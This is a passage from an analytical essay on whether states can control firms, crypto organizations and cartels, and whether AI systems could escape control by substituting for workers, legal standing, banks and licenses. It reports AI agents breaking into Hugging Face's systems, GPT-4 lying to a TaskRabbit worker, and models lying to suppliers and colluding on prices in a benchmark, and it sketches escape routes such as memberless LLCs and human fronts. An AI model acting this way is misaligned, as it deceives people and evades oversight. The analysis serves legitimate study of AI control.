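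The state could also pressure some relayers, the businesses that help users make withdrawals. Every withdrawal costs a fee in ether, and paying it from a known address can reveal the user. A relayer pays the fee instead and deducts it, along with its own charge, from the money withdrawn. One relayer in 2022 was Chainalysis, which later helped the government build its case against a Tornado Cash developer, according to court documents cited in The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). A company with an office and American customers is easy to deter. But users don't need a relayer, and anyone with enough tokens can become one.

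Smart contracts on Ethereum depend on validators, the people and companies whose computers approve its records. Willett wrote that smart contracts do not require validators. They do not need one to run the business, but validators must approve the block of transactions that contains each deposit or withdrawal. Validators take turns proposing a block every twelve seconds. If 90 percent of them left out Tornado Cash transactions, a withdrawal would wait an average of ten turns, or about two minutes. A large majority could stop Tornado Cash completely by rejecting any block that contained one of its transactions. That would take coordination among people in many countries, most of whom have no legal duty to the United States.

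Tornado Cash therefore still needed human cooperation, but not from any particular person. A refinery needs its own engineers, and a court can order them to stop work. Tornado Cash needs only a few willing people from a very large pool, most of whom a court cannot identify or reach.

Governments could enforce the law against the developers much more easily. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev in August 2022, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to more than five years in prison, which he appealed. American prosecutors charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of a money-transmitting offense but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion.

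As of August 2026, Storm's motion for acquittal was undecided and the judge had set his retrial for 26 April 2027. According to DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports him, he faces up to five years in prison on the count on which he was convicted and up to 40 years on the other two. Members of Congress proposed a bill in February 2026 to protect programmers from such prosecutions.

The threat of prison may deter other programmers from writing a similar program, or persuade them to keep a way of stopping it. But threatening Storm with prison gives the state no control over Tornado Cash, because he could not shut down the pools. Yudkowsky's point that the state can threaten executives personally assumes that they can still change what the firm does. With software like this, the state has to make the threat before the developers give up control.

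The pools' resistance to state control does not show that an organization with goals of its own could escape just as easily. The pools are a group agent only in a very weak sense, if at all. They carry out one fixed procedure and cannot find new customers or repair a flaw in their code. Willett called them a tool. Some of their resistance comes from this simplicity, since a program that nobody needs to update has no staff for the state to threaten.

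### THORChain and the companies around it

THORChain, an online exchange for swapping cryptocurrencies, is a more active organization than Tornado Cash. A network of about a hundred computers in many countries runs it. On 29 October 2026 hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, and American officials blamed North Korea, which denies it. Two days later the FBI published the thieves' wallet addresses and asked service providers, including THORChain's operators, to block them.

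The companies that had issued some of the stolen tokens froze about $2.85 billion, or 45 percent of the total. Howcroft reports in *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* that more than $600 million of the stolen money passed through THORChain, though this figure may count some money twice. The swaps may have earned THORChain up to $1 million in fees. THORChain states on its website that it does not censor transactions.

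The issuers have bank accounts, customers and legal addresses, and they were technically able to freeze the tokens. Their cooperation protected nearly half the money within a month, before anyone had to catch the thieves. THORChain's operators also have some power to stop trading, and they suspended the network in 2021 after hackers robbed it. They therefore chose not to block the stolen money. The FBI had only asked them to block it, so this case does not show what would happen if several countries prosecuted them.

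### Whether a lack of recognition keeps organizations weak

Someone who thinks firms are controllable because their capabilities are limited could object that these organizations are poor test cases. They can't borrow from ordinary banks, raise money from the public or enforce a contract in court, so they stay weaker than large firms. On this view, withholding recognition already limits them, and the state does not need to do much more.

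In *Disorganized Crime* (1983), the economist Peter Reuter found that illegal gambling and loan-sharking businesses in New York tended to be small and short-lived. One reason he gave is that an illegal business that grows has more employees who could inform the police. Another is that it has trouble attracting outside investors, because it can't show them reliable accounts and they can't sue if it cheats them.

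The cartel estimates fit this. The cartels had about 175,000 members in total, but the largest, the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, had about 31,000, compared with AT&T's million employees, and many others had only about 200. Disputes between cartels also killed nearly 4 percent of their members in 2021, more than the state imprisoned. A company whose competitors killed 4 percent of its staff every year would struggle to build anything as complicated as a telephone network.

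But an organization that is bad at producing things can still do a lot of harm. Mexico had about 34,000 homicides in 2021, many connected with organized crime. Pemex, the state oil company, put its losses from fuel theft directed by cartels at $1.6 billion a year. A small team of programmers made it harder to trace money that the US government says paid for North Korean weapons.

The objection also makes the comparison with large firms more informative. If states could control firms mainly because firms have limited capabilities, weaker organizations should be easier to control. The cartels are weaker than the largest legal firms in most respects, yet Mexico has had far more trouble controlling them. In September 1982, its president nationalized nearly all the country's private banks by decree, and government-appointed managers were soon running them. A decree could not have done that to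 a cartel, even one with far fewer employees than a bank.

The cartels differ from the banks in more than legal recognition. They are secret and armed, and they recruit people who already accept a high risk of prison or death. They also bribe and threaten officials, which weakens the Mexican state when it confronts them. Some of these differences follow from the lack of recognition, since a business that cannot sue needs another way to collect debts. Others follow from the illegality of the drug trade, so a cartel would still have gunmen even if it were registered as a company.

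Ooki DAO had no gunmen and did not hide its existence, so it better shows the effect of lacking legal recognition by itself. A court dealt with the lack of recognition in a few months by treating the DAO as an association. The remaining obstacles were that its members were anonymous and its software was hard to stop. This suggests that a state can control an unregistered organization through the law if it can find the people in charge and they can still change what the organization does.

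## Whether AI systems could do without workers, courts, banks and licenses

Companies run nearly all advanced AI systems today, and those companies depend on much the same things as Standard Oil did. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, have employees who can quit, bank accounts that a court can freeze, corporate charters and rented data centers. A government that wants to change or withdraw a model can order its developer to do so, as the US government did with two of Anthropic's models in 2026. The evidence on controlling firms therefore applies directly to AI developers.

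The argument that firms can be controlled because they rely on human cooperation and legal recognition would apply less well to a company that had replaced enough staff with AI that a walkout no longer threatened it, though courts could still deal with that company like any other. It would apply least well to an AI system that operated without any company to answer for it. Such a system would need substitutes for staff, legal standing, money and permits, as well as chips and electricity from suppliers who might refuse it.

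### Whether AI can run a small business

A firm needs people to make decisions and carry them out. An AI system that replaced them would have to make sensible decisions for months, and would need robots or hired people for the physical work. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as e-mail), tested decision-making by letting Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

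Claude ran a vending machine in an office as an experiment. Its instructions, quoted in part in Willison's *Project Vend*, said that it owned the machine and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claude chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers in the office chat program, while Andon Labs handled the stock. According to The Decoder, it found suppliers for unusual requests but turned down $100 for a product worth $15. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss. At one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

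Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools for tracking customers and costs, and more machines, including ones in New York and London. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to requiring Claude to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Adding a second AI as chief executive helped much less. It cut discounts by about 80 percent, but tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model.

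People still did much of the work. They delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and checked every purchase, because Claude had no way to pay for anything itself. An employee also stopped Claude and its AI chief executive from signing a contract to fix the future price of onions by telling them that a 1958 federal law forbids it. Claude offered somebody a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal also outwitted it. In their newsroom, it started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

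Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven real vending machines, with total sales of a little over $14,000. Andon Labs can test many more models in simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) presented the first version of the simulation, in which every model had some runs that went wrong. Models misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and then rarely recovered.

The current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and a simulated year to make as much money as it can. The model pays $2 a day for its location and loses the game if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. It has to find suppliers and haggle with them, and some of them try to cheat it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the best average result, $15,515, and Claude Opus 5 averages $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds three newer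 models and reports averages of $9,235 for Opus 5.5, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $10,537 for Grok 4.7.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The best model earns about a quarter of that. The top score has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, a model would reach the human figure in a little under five years, though linear extrapolation from past scores is a weak guide to future ones.

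The simulation gives each model a bank account, an address and willing suppliers, so it tests whether a model can manage a business but not whether it could get the things that other people can withhold. Real suppliers might also stop cooperating. Andon Labs found that all three of the newer models lied to suppliers. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had made the number up on purpose. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, told a new supplier that its old one had charged about a fifth less than it really had. A real supplier who found out could refuse further orders or sue.

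When several models ran machines at the same location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Rival AI systems can evidently collude, so competition may not keep them in check, but whether they collude seems to depend heavily on the model.

Results in the real economy are much worse than in the simulation. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists fifteen businesses that AI models thought up themselves, selling things like funeral programs and translations. By early December 2026, ten of the businesses had sold nothing and the other five had made twelve sales in total. All fifteen had lost money, about $2,700 altogether. So far these models have not shown that they can find paying customers for a business of their own, though many human start-ups also sell almost nothing at first.

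### The shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs also opened a shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco on 1 April 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the premise of the original vending machine as an AI running a business with no human input, but the shop had a fair amount of human input. A Claude agent named Luna chose the goods, interviewed applicants by video call and managed two human employees. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna had $100,000 and a corporate credit card, while Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The lease totals $270,000, which is more than Luna's budget, so the landlord had to rely on the company. Andon Labs also helped with permits, according to Soha's *AI trong kinh doanh*.

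Claude, under the name Luna, needed more help with the shop's first dismissal than the title of Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026) suggests. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it and let the lateness continue for months. Andon Labs then told it to look for the policy. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* explains that Luna at first recommended only a formal warning. A human manager asked it to consider whether the job was really right for the employee, which one of the founders later admitted was a leading question. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

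The shop's balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to Profile's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*. Some of the money went into setting up the shop, so the drop overstates its running losses, but it still wasn't profitable in September.

Andon Market depends much more on the few people behind Luna, its AI manager, than on the employees Luna manages. If those employees walked out, Luna could advertise for new ones within minutes, but without the staff of Andon Labs the shop would soon have nobody to deal with the landlord, the permits and Luna's memory. A state that wanted to close the shop would go to Andon Labs, which owns the subsidiary that runs it.

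### How much of their own research AI performs

AI that could replace an AI developer's staff would matter far more than AI that could replace a shopkeeper. If a developer's models could design and train their successors, the developer would be much less vulnerable to a walkout by its researchers, and the models would depend less on the developer.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on this. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its programs in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a September post about the pace of AI development, Anthropic used a broader measure and reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work that counted as led by Claude.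 Anthropic used its own models to decide which work counted, so a model that overestimated Claude's part would have inflated the figure.

The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose what to research. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

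Kirgis and colleagues ran a small independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026. They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, though they fit OpenAI's account of systems that are better at carrying out research than at choosing or judging it.

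None of these percentages measures how much a developer still needs its staff. If AI can do nine of the ten steps in a research project, it performs 90 percent of the work, but the project still stops if the researchers who must do the remaining step walk out. Conversely, people might still perform half of the work because they are good at it and already employed, although AI could take over at short notice and do it nearly as well. To find out which case is closer to the truth, a developer would have to run a project without its researchers for a few months.

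Even partial automation could make employees less of a check on a company, because fewer people would know what it was doing. Suppose each person who learns of a seriously harmful plan has a 5 percent chance of reporting it to the authorities, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is more than 99 percent if 100 people know, about 64 percent if 20 know, and about 23 percent if five know. A company that needed only five people could also choose them for their loyalty.

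The figures leave out some power that the remaining staff still have, because they can shut down a training run or cancel an agent's access. AI agents have already acted outside the limits their developers set. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By OpenAI's account, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI realized only on 20 July, a week after it ended, that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's staff then contained the agents, so they still had the means to refuse cooperation, but until then they hadn't known they had a reason to.

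### Hiring people who do not know whom they serve

An AI system that can't do physical work can pay people to do it. The system would still depend on human cooperation, but a state may find it harder to use that dependence to control the system, because people can't refuse to work for an AI if they don't know they are doing so.

Some applicants to Andon Market did not realize that an AI was interviewing them. One remarked that the interviewer's camera seemed to be off, and Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. Soha reports that Luna always admitted this when asked, but did not always bring it up first. Luna had left it out of the job advertisement to avoid confusing or putting off candidates before they had read about the job.

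OpenAI described a more deliberate deception in its 2023 report on GPT-4. During a test, the model asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit for help with a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to be a person with poor eyesight, and the worker helped. Researchers had set up the test and helped the model through it, so it wasn't looking for a worker on its own initiative.

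People may be willing to work for an AI even when they know it is one. One employee of Andon Market told a reporter that he found working for an AI disgusting but needed the job, according to Profile. His position is unusually secure, since Dagens PS's *Kom för sent till jobbet* notes that Andon Labs formally employs him and that his pay has the usual legal protection. A worker hired by an AI system with no company behind it could not sue anybody for unpaid wages. He might ask for payment in advance or much higher pay, which would make labor more expensive for such a system than for an ordinary firm.

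A state can respond by telling people whom they are working for. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one, unless it is obvious. An AI system that was hiding from its developer would be unlikely to comply. The state could still publish the accounts and company names the system was using and make it a crime to work for them, much as every treasurer learned at once from the Standard Oil decree which payments were illegal. This would work only after somebody had discovered the system, and it would work better against a business with twenty regular suppliers than against one that pays a different stranger for each small task.

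### Putting an AI in charge of an ordinary company

A firm needs legal recognition to own property securely and to have its contracts enforced. An AI system has no such recognition, but it may not need its own, because it could control a company that already has it.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, lets two computer programs form a binding contract even if no person reviews the terms. The parties to the contract are the people or companies that use the programs. A company can therefore let an AI system buy, sell and negotiate for it, and its counterparties can enforce the resulting contracts.

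Normally some human owns the company and can overrule the AI. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that this person could leave. A limited liability company, or LLC, is a flexible form of business whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules themselves in an operating agreement. Bayern's method has four steps:

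1. A person sets up an LLC in the usual way and is its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement for it.
3. The agreement requires the LLC to do whatever a particular software system decides.
4. She withdraws, and the LLC has no members.

The LLC would still be a legal person, so it could own property and make contracts, and only the software would decide what it did. A model statute that many states have adopted dissolves an LLC that has had no members for 90 days in a row. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could cancel this rule, because the statute lists the rules that an agreement can't change and this one isn't among them. If a court disagreed, two LLCs could each own the other, so that each would always have a member although no human owned either.

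Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted that this could work but thought it was dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that software could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries. He expected such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to imprison helps most. The company would also give the software an identity under which it could do business without revealing that it was software. LoPucki doubted that governments could prevent this. They often don't know who controls the companies they register, a company can move to another jurisdiction cheaply, and jurisdictions compete for registrations. Such competition led New Jersey to give Standard Oil's owners the holding company they needed. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a law that would have required them to report their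 owners to the federal government.

Matthew Scherer replied to Bayern in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts would not read the statutes this way, since no legislature had meant to create companies that nobody controls. Bayern answered in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that Scherer had predicted what judges would dislike but had not shown that Bayern misread the statutes. Bayern may be right about the text, but an operating agreement is an agreement among members, and a judge could easily find that it has no force once the company has no members. No court seems to have decided the question.

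The dispute matters less for control than it might seem. If Bayern is right, the company still has an address, accounts and assets, and a court can freeze or dissolve it once somebody sues. It would be easier to deal with than Tornado Cash, which had no owner and could not be switched off. A legislature that disliked memberless companies could also abolish them by amending one section of a statute. If Scherer is right, an AI system could get nearly the same result by finding a person who would own the company and follow the system's suggestions. LoPucki's point about hidden control seems the most serious, because a court won't act against a company until somebody notices that something is wrong.

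Several states have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah has barred its courts and agencies from recognizing AI as a legal person since 2024. None of these laws would prevent Bayern's method, because the legal person it uses is an LLC, which all three states still recognize as one.

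Ohio's House Bill 469, from September 2025, comes much closer. It would forbid AI systems to own property or to serve as a director, officer or manager of a company. In late 2025 it was before a state House committee. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, already requires a corporation's directors to be human, but lets any legal person manage an LLC. Since 2021, Wyoming has let software manage a certain type of LLC, provided that somebody can still update the code. Argentina's bill would also allow companies without an ordinary workforce, but would still require a human administrator.

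Companies and courts outside these places could still refuse. A bank or a landlord can ask who is behind an LLC before dealing with it. Some kinds of property must also originate with a human. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor under American patent law. An AI-run company could buy patents from people, but it could not patent something its AI had invented alone.

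### Banks and digital wallets

Most firms need a bank to receive and send money. American banks have to verify who their customers are, and when a company opens an account, they have generally had to identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of it and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. Bayern's LLC would have no owner to name, but the bank would still need to identify an individual who runs it. An AI system can't fill that role, so somebody would have to let it use their name or it would have to invent one. The bank can later close the account if it becomes suspicious, and it has a strong reason to do so because regulators punish banks for careless checks.

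A digital wallet requires no such check. It is a pair of cryptographic keys that a computer can create in a fraction of a second. Whoever has the private key can spend the tokens. In May 2025 the exchange Coinbase released x402, a protocol that lets software pay a website in digital dollars as part of an ordinary web request. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, the user signs a statement of what the agent may buy, so a seller can trace the purchase to a person who authorized it. If enough sellers insisted on that kind of proof, software with only a wallet could not buy very much.

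People have already given a good deal of money to an AI system. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that a New Zealander, Andy Ayrey, set up to post on social media. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, and strangers later sent it tokens that were at one time worth more than a million dollars. But Ayrey controlled the wallet and could spend or withhold the money, so the case provides little evidence about whether an AI could keep money without a trusted human.

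Some tokens are easier to seize than others. The companies that issue digital dollars can freeze them at any address, as some did after the Binance theft. The GENIUS Act, an American law of July 2025, requires the issuers it covers to be able to do so on a lawful order. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could freeze them, but their prices swing widely, and the large exchanges that convert them into ordinary money check customers' identities much as banks do. An AI system that kept half its savings in digital dollars and half in ether could lose the digital dollars to a single order and might then have trouble spending the ether.

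An AI system would also need an income. GPT-6 Sol's simulated year in Vending-Bench cost only $104 in fees, far less than it earned. But those fees go to OpenAI, which can cut off a customer. To avoid depending on its developer, a system would have to rent machines itself. If it needed eight chips at $2 an hour each, it would pay about $140,000 a year, nine times the best Vending-Bench result. It could cover this by running ten such businesses on the same machines, or by finding better-paid work such as programming. The fifteen real businesses lost money even with human help, which suggests that AI systems were still some way from doing this in late 2026. A system could also steal, which requires no customer's consent but would give the victim and the police a reason to look for it.

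### Which activities need a license

Governments require licenses for many activities in which a careless or dishonest business could do serious harm. In the United States a firm needs one to take deposits, transmit money, sell insurance, run an airline or operate a nuclear plant. Doctors, lawyers, electricians and many others need personal licenses, and about a fifth of American workers hold one. An AI system can't take the bar exam or hold a medical license. It would need a licensed company or person to act for it, or a change in the rules.

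Regulators have begun to let AI systems do some licensed work, but they give the permission to a company. In January 2026 Utah announced that a system from the company Doctronic could renew certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, once doctors had reviewed the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. Utah can withdraw the permission if the system makes dangerous mistakes.

California used such a power against driverless taxis. On 24 October 2023, its Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise took its driverless cars off California's roads at once and stopped them in the rest of the country two days later. The cars had no drivers who could have refused to work, but the suspension was still effective because Cruise's managers chose to comply and because police can easily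 spot a driverless car without a permit. This is some evidence that states can control a business through its license even after machines have replaced the workforce.

Much of what AI systems do best needs no license. Anyone may write software, translate documents, do scientific research, give most kinds of business advice or trade with their own money. Running a shop requires permission for some things but not others. Andon Market needed permits, which its founders had to help Luna with, but choosing and pricing the candles required no license. A system could avoid licensing by sticking to work it can do online. It would give up some very profitable industries but still have a large market.

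AI systems therefore probably depend less on licenses than on workers, courts or banks. Governments chose which activities to license based on the dangers people pose, and they assumed that few people would want to do great harm with a computer and that those who did would be fairly easy to punish. Governments could extend licensing to new activities, such as training the most capable models. An honest developer would have to comply, but a system operating in secret would ignore the requirement, as it would other legal requirements. Licensing would still affect such a system indirectly if its suppliers had licenses they could lose.

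### What a human accomplice could supply

These substitutes are hard to obtain separately, but a single willing person could provide several at once. She could own the LLC, open its bank account, sign the lease and apply for the permits, while the AI made all the decisions. Andon Labs does roughly this for Luna, openly and with safeguards. Someone else might do it secretly, either for money, because she believed in the AI's goals, or without understanding what she was helping.

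Such a person would make the AI system much more capable, but easier to control. The state could threaten her with prison, seize what she held for the system and offer her a lighter sentence for cooperating. She could also keep the money, since an AI without legal recognition can't sue her. The system might protect itself by using many people who each held a small part of its assets, but any of them could talk to the police, as in the illegal businesses that Reuter studied.

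In the table, "shown" means someone has done it in practice, "plausible" means it would need only modest improvements or an accomplice, and "speculative" means it would need abilities or conditions nobody has demonstrated.

| Dependence | Shown | Plausible | Speculative | Who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | AI manages a small shop with frequent human help; by developers' own figures, it performs a growing share of their research | A developer keeps most of its work going through a mass walkout | AI builds, powers and repairs its own hardware without people | Remaining staff, contractors, and workers who learn whom they serve |
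| Courts and property | AI makes binding deals for companies that humans own | An AI secretly controls a company through a human owner, or through a company without members | AI keeps valuable property safe with no court's protection | Registries, judges, legislatures, and anyone who asks who is behind the company |
| Banks | Software holds and spends digital tokens; people have given money to an AI whose wallet a human controlled | An AI pays for its own computing for months from what it earns or steals | AI finances large projects despite the efforts of issuers, exchanges and sellers to stop it | Banks, token issuers, exchanges, and sellers who want proof of a human buyer |
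| Licenses | AI does unlicensed work online; licensed companies use it to drive cars and renew prescriptions | A licensed person acts as a front for an AI | AI does regulated work openly and on a large scale against regulators' orders | Regulators, license holders, and customers who check for a license |

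## What is lost by studying only firms that were controlled

Standard Oil and AT&T are well-known examples of state control because a state did control them. Anyone who draws lessons for AI from a list of such firms is selecting on the outcome, or choosing cases because they ended in the result to be explained. The list leaves out firms that states never tried to control and firms that they tried and failed to control. Most of the evidence about why control works when it does comes from those firms.

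### Why a shared feature may explain nothing

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how easily studying only successes misleads good researchers. Many scholars trying to explain why some developing countries grew so fast studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept tight control over labor during their years of fastest growth, so many of them concluded that repressing labor helps an economy grow. Geddes rated labor repression on a scale from 1 to 4 in a much larger group of developing countries that included slow growers. Differences in repression accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in growth, and growth was slightly lower where repression was higher. The five successes had never been evidence for the theory, though Geddes did not claim to have disproved it, since some other factor might be hiding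 a real effect.

The same mistake is easy to make with firms. Suppose that 200 firms became very powerful over a century, that all of them had employees and corporate charters, and that states broke up or took over 20 of them. A researcher who studies only those 20 will find that they all depended on employees and charters, and may conclude that this explains why the states succeeded. But the other 180 firms depended on them too. States controlled 10 percent of the firms with employees and charters, but there were no firms without them to compare against. Dependence on employees and charters may have been necessary for control in all 20 cases, but it cannot explain why states controlled those 20 firms and not the other 180.

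A difference between firms could explain why states controlled these 20 and not the other 180, but the 20 cases alone would not reveal it. Suppose 16 of the 20 had been through a public scandal. If only 34 of the other 180 had been through one, states controlled 32 percent of the firms with a scandal and about 3 percent of those without, so scandals look important. If 144 of the 180 had been through one, the rate is 10 percent in both groups, and scandals look irrelevant. A researcher who studies only the controlled firms would find scandals at 16 of 20 in either case.

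Selecting on the outcome can also hide a real cause. Collier and Mahoney (1996) illustrate this in *Insights and Pitfalls* with invented data on regional governments, which perform better when citizens are more involved in public life. Across all the governments, each extra point of involvement goes with 0.77 points of performance. Among the best performers alone, the figure drops to 0.18. A government with uninvolved citizens gets into the top group only if something else helped it a great deal, so involvement seems to matter little there. Similarly, a state might have to try exceptionally hard to control a firm that hardly depends on anyone. If a researcher studied only controlled firms, the independent ones would then look about as controllable as the rest, and the researcher would underestimate how much dependence matters.

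Collier and Mahoney argue that cases that all ended the same way can still eliminate explanations, though some methodologists think such cases teach nothing about causes. A single controlled firm that lacked a supposed enabling condition shows that control does not always require it. Yukos, for example, was controlled without a foreign court's approval. But finding that twenty controlled firms all had employees would not prove that employees were necessary.

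### Every firm has had people in it

Adding the 180 missing firms would help researchers assess the effects of scandals, foreign allies and anything else that varied, but not the effect of human membership, because every firm anyone has observed had human members. Collier and Mahoney treat this as a separate problem from selection on the outcome: when a suspected cause never varies, researchers have nothing to compare it with, however well they chose their cases. Comparing these firms therefore cannot show whether their human members are the main reason states can control them or are irrelevant.

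Firms differ in how much they need people. AT&T kept most calls going in 1983 without 675,000 of its workers, and some software organizations run with almost no staff. Comparing these cases can show whether control gets harder as workers become fewer or easier to replace, and can provide evidence against the claim that control requires a large workforce.

Going from a few people to none weakens control of a firm much more than going from thousands to dozens. Suppose a court order works if at least one person able to carry it out agrees to, and each agrees independently with a probability of 10 percent. With 1,000 people the order is practically certain to work, and with 50 it works 99.5 percent of the time. A researcher whose firms all fall in that range would see almost no effect of numbers and might expect the order to work on a firm with nobody in it. But the probability is 88 percent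 with 20 people, 41 percent with five and zero with none. Over part of the range, having fewer people could also make a firm easier to control. A firm with one indispensable owner may be easier to control than a firm with thousands of replaceable managers, because the state has to find and threaten only one person.

We can partly make up for the missing cases by reasoning about how control works. The 1911 decree against Standard Oil threatened officers and employees with punishment for contempt, so we can infer that this threat would not have worked against a firm that had neither. But this reasoning does not show whether the judges would have found another method that worked.

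Geddes describes a related problem that even a complete sample does not avoid. If rivals conquered every state that failed to adopt some military innovation in the sixteenth century, every state in the eighteenth century would have it, so a study of those later states could not reveal its importance. Firms may have been selected in a similar way. Governments grant firms their charters and rarely let them keep armies. An organization that escaped its government's control completely might end up governing territory itself, and people might then stop counting it as a firm.

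### The East India Company and United Fruit

The uncontrolled firms include some that the state could not control and others that it did not want to. Suppose the state tried to control 50 of 200 firms and succeeded with 20. It succeeded in 40 percent of its attempts and controlled 10 percent of all the firms, but the share it could have controlled may differ from both figures. That share could be anywhere from 10 percent, if none of the 150 untried firms would have given way, to 85 percent (170 firms), if all of them would have. Researchers can narrow this range only by studying the histories of particular firms.

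The English East India Company came closer than most firms to being a government. Elizabeth I chartered it on 31 December 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. The company won control of Bengal after a battle in 1757 and collected the province's taxes from 1765. By a common estimate it had about 260,000 soldiers in 1803, roughly twice as many as the British army had.

The Company still needed its charter, credit in London, and thousands of British officers and Indian soldiers. Yet when famine killed at least a million people in Bengal in 1769–70, Parliament had done little more than claim £400,000 a year from the Company's revenue. It began to regulate the Company's rule in 1773, after the Company ran short of cash and asked for a loan. In 1783 the House of Commons passed a bill to put commissioners in charge of the Company, but George III let it be known that he would regard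 any lord who voted for it as an enemy, and the House of Lords rejected it. An act of 1784 let a government board direct the Company's political decisions. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading in 1833. Much of the Company's Indian army rebelled in 1857, and the Crown took over the Company's rule the next year. About 10,000 of the Company's European soldiers then left rather than accept the terms of their transfer to the Crown, but this did not stop the takeover.

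A list of controlled firms would include the East India Company because the Crown took over its rule of India in 1858, and would correctly record that it had employees and a charter. But it also had both in 1770, when London controlled very little of what it did in Bengal. The Company's need for money and Parliament's desire to intervene did change.

For most of this time the British state was probably able to restrain the East India Company but unwilling to. There is little sign that the Company's army would have fought Britain. But some members of Parliament owned Company stock or had made their fortunes in its service. A firm with enough influence over a government can escape control in a way that later looks like the government's free choice, so it is not always clear whether a government was unable to act or chose not to.

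United Fruit, an American banana company, is a better example of a firm that a state tried and failed to control. In the early 1950s it was Guatemala's largest landowner and controlled the country's main railroad and its Atlantic port. A June 1952 law let the government take uncultivated land on large estates and pay for it in bonds, at the value the owner had declared for tax. The government took nearly 400,000 acres from United Fruit. It offered about $600,000 for one large tract, but the US State Department demanded nearly $16 million.

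In February 1953, Guatemala's supreme court tried to suspend the land reform. Congress dismissed the judges who had voted to suspend it, and the seizures continued. The government therefore did not need the original judges' approval, a point the Yukos case did not test.

Guatemala's government could not hold out against the United States. In June 1954 a small force that the CIA had armed and trained invaded the country. Guatemalan officers would not fight for President Jacobo Árbenz because they feared that American troops would follow, and he resigned on 27 June. The new government gave United Fruit its land back. Historians disagree about how much Washington cared about the company and how much about communism.

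Five days after Árbenz resigned, the US Justice Department sued United Fruit under the Sherman Act. The company settled in 1958 and agreed to create a competitor out of part of its business. It had employees, property and legal standing in both the United States and Guatemala. Only the United States, the stronger state, could control it, even though Guatemala had legal authority and held most of the land. This favors the view that control depends on force. It also fits the limited-capability explanation, if a firm's capability includes the help it gets from a friendly government.

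### Microsoft, Google and Meta

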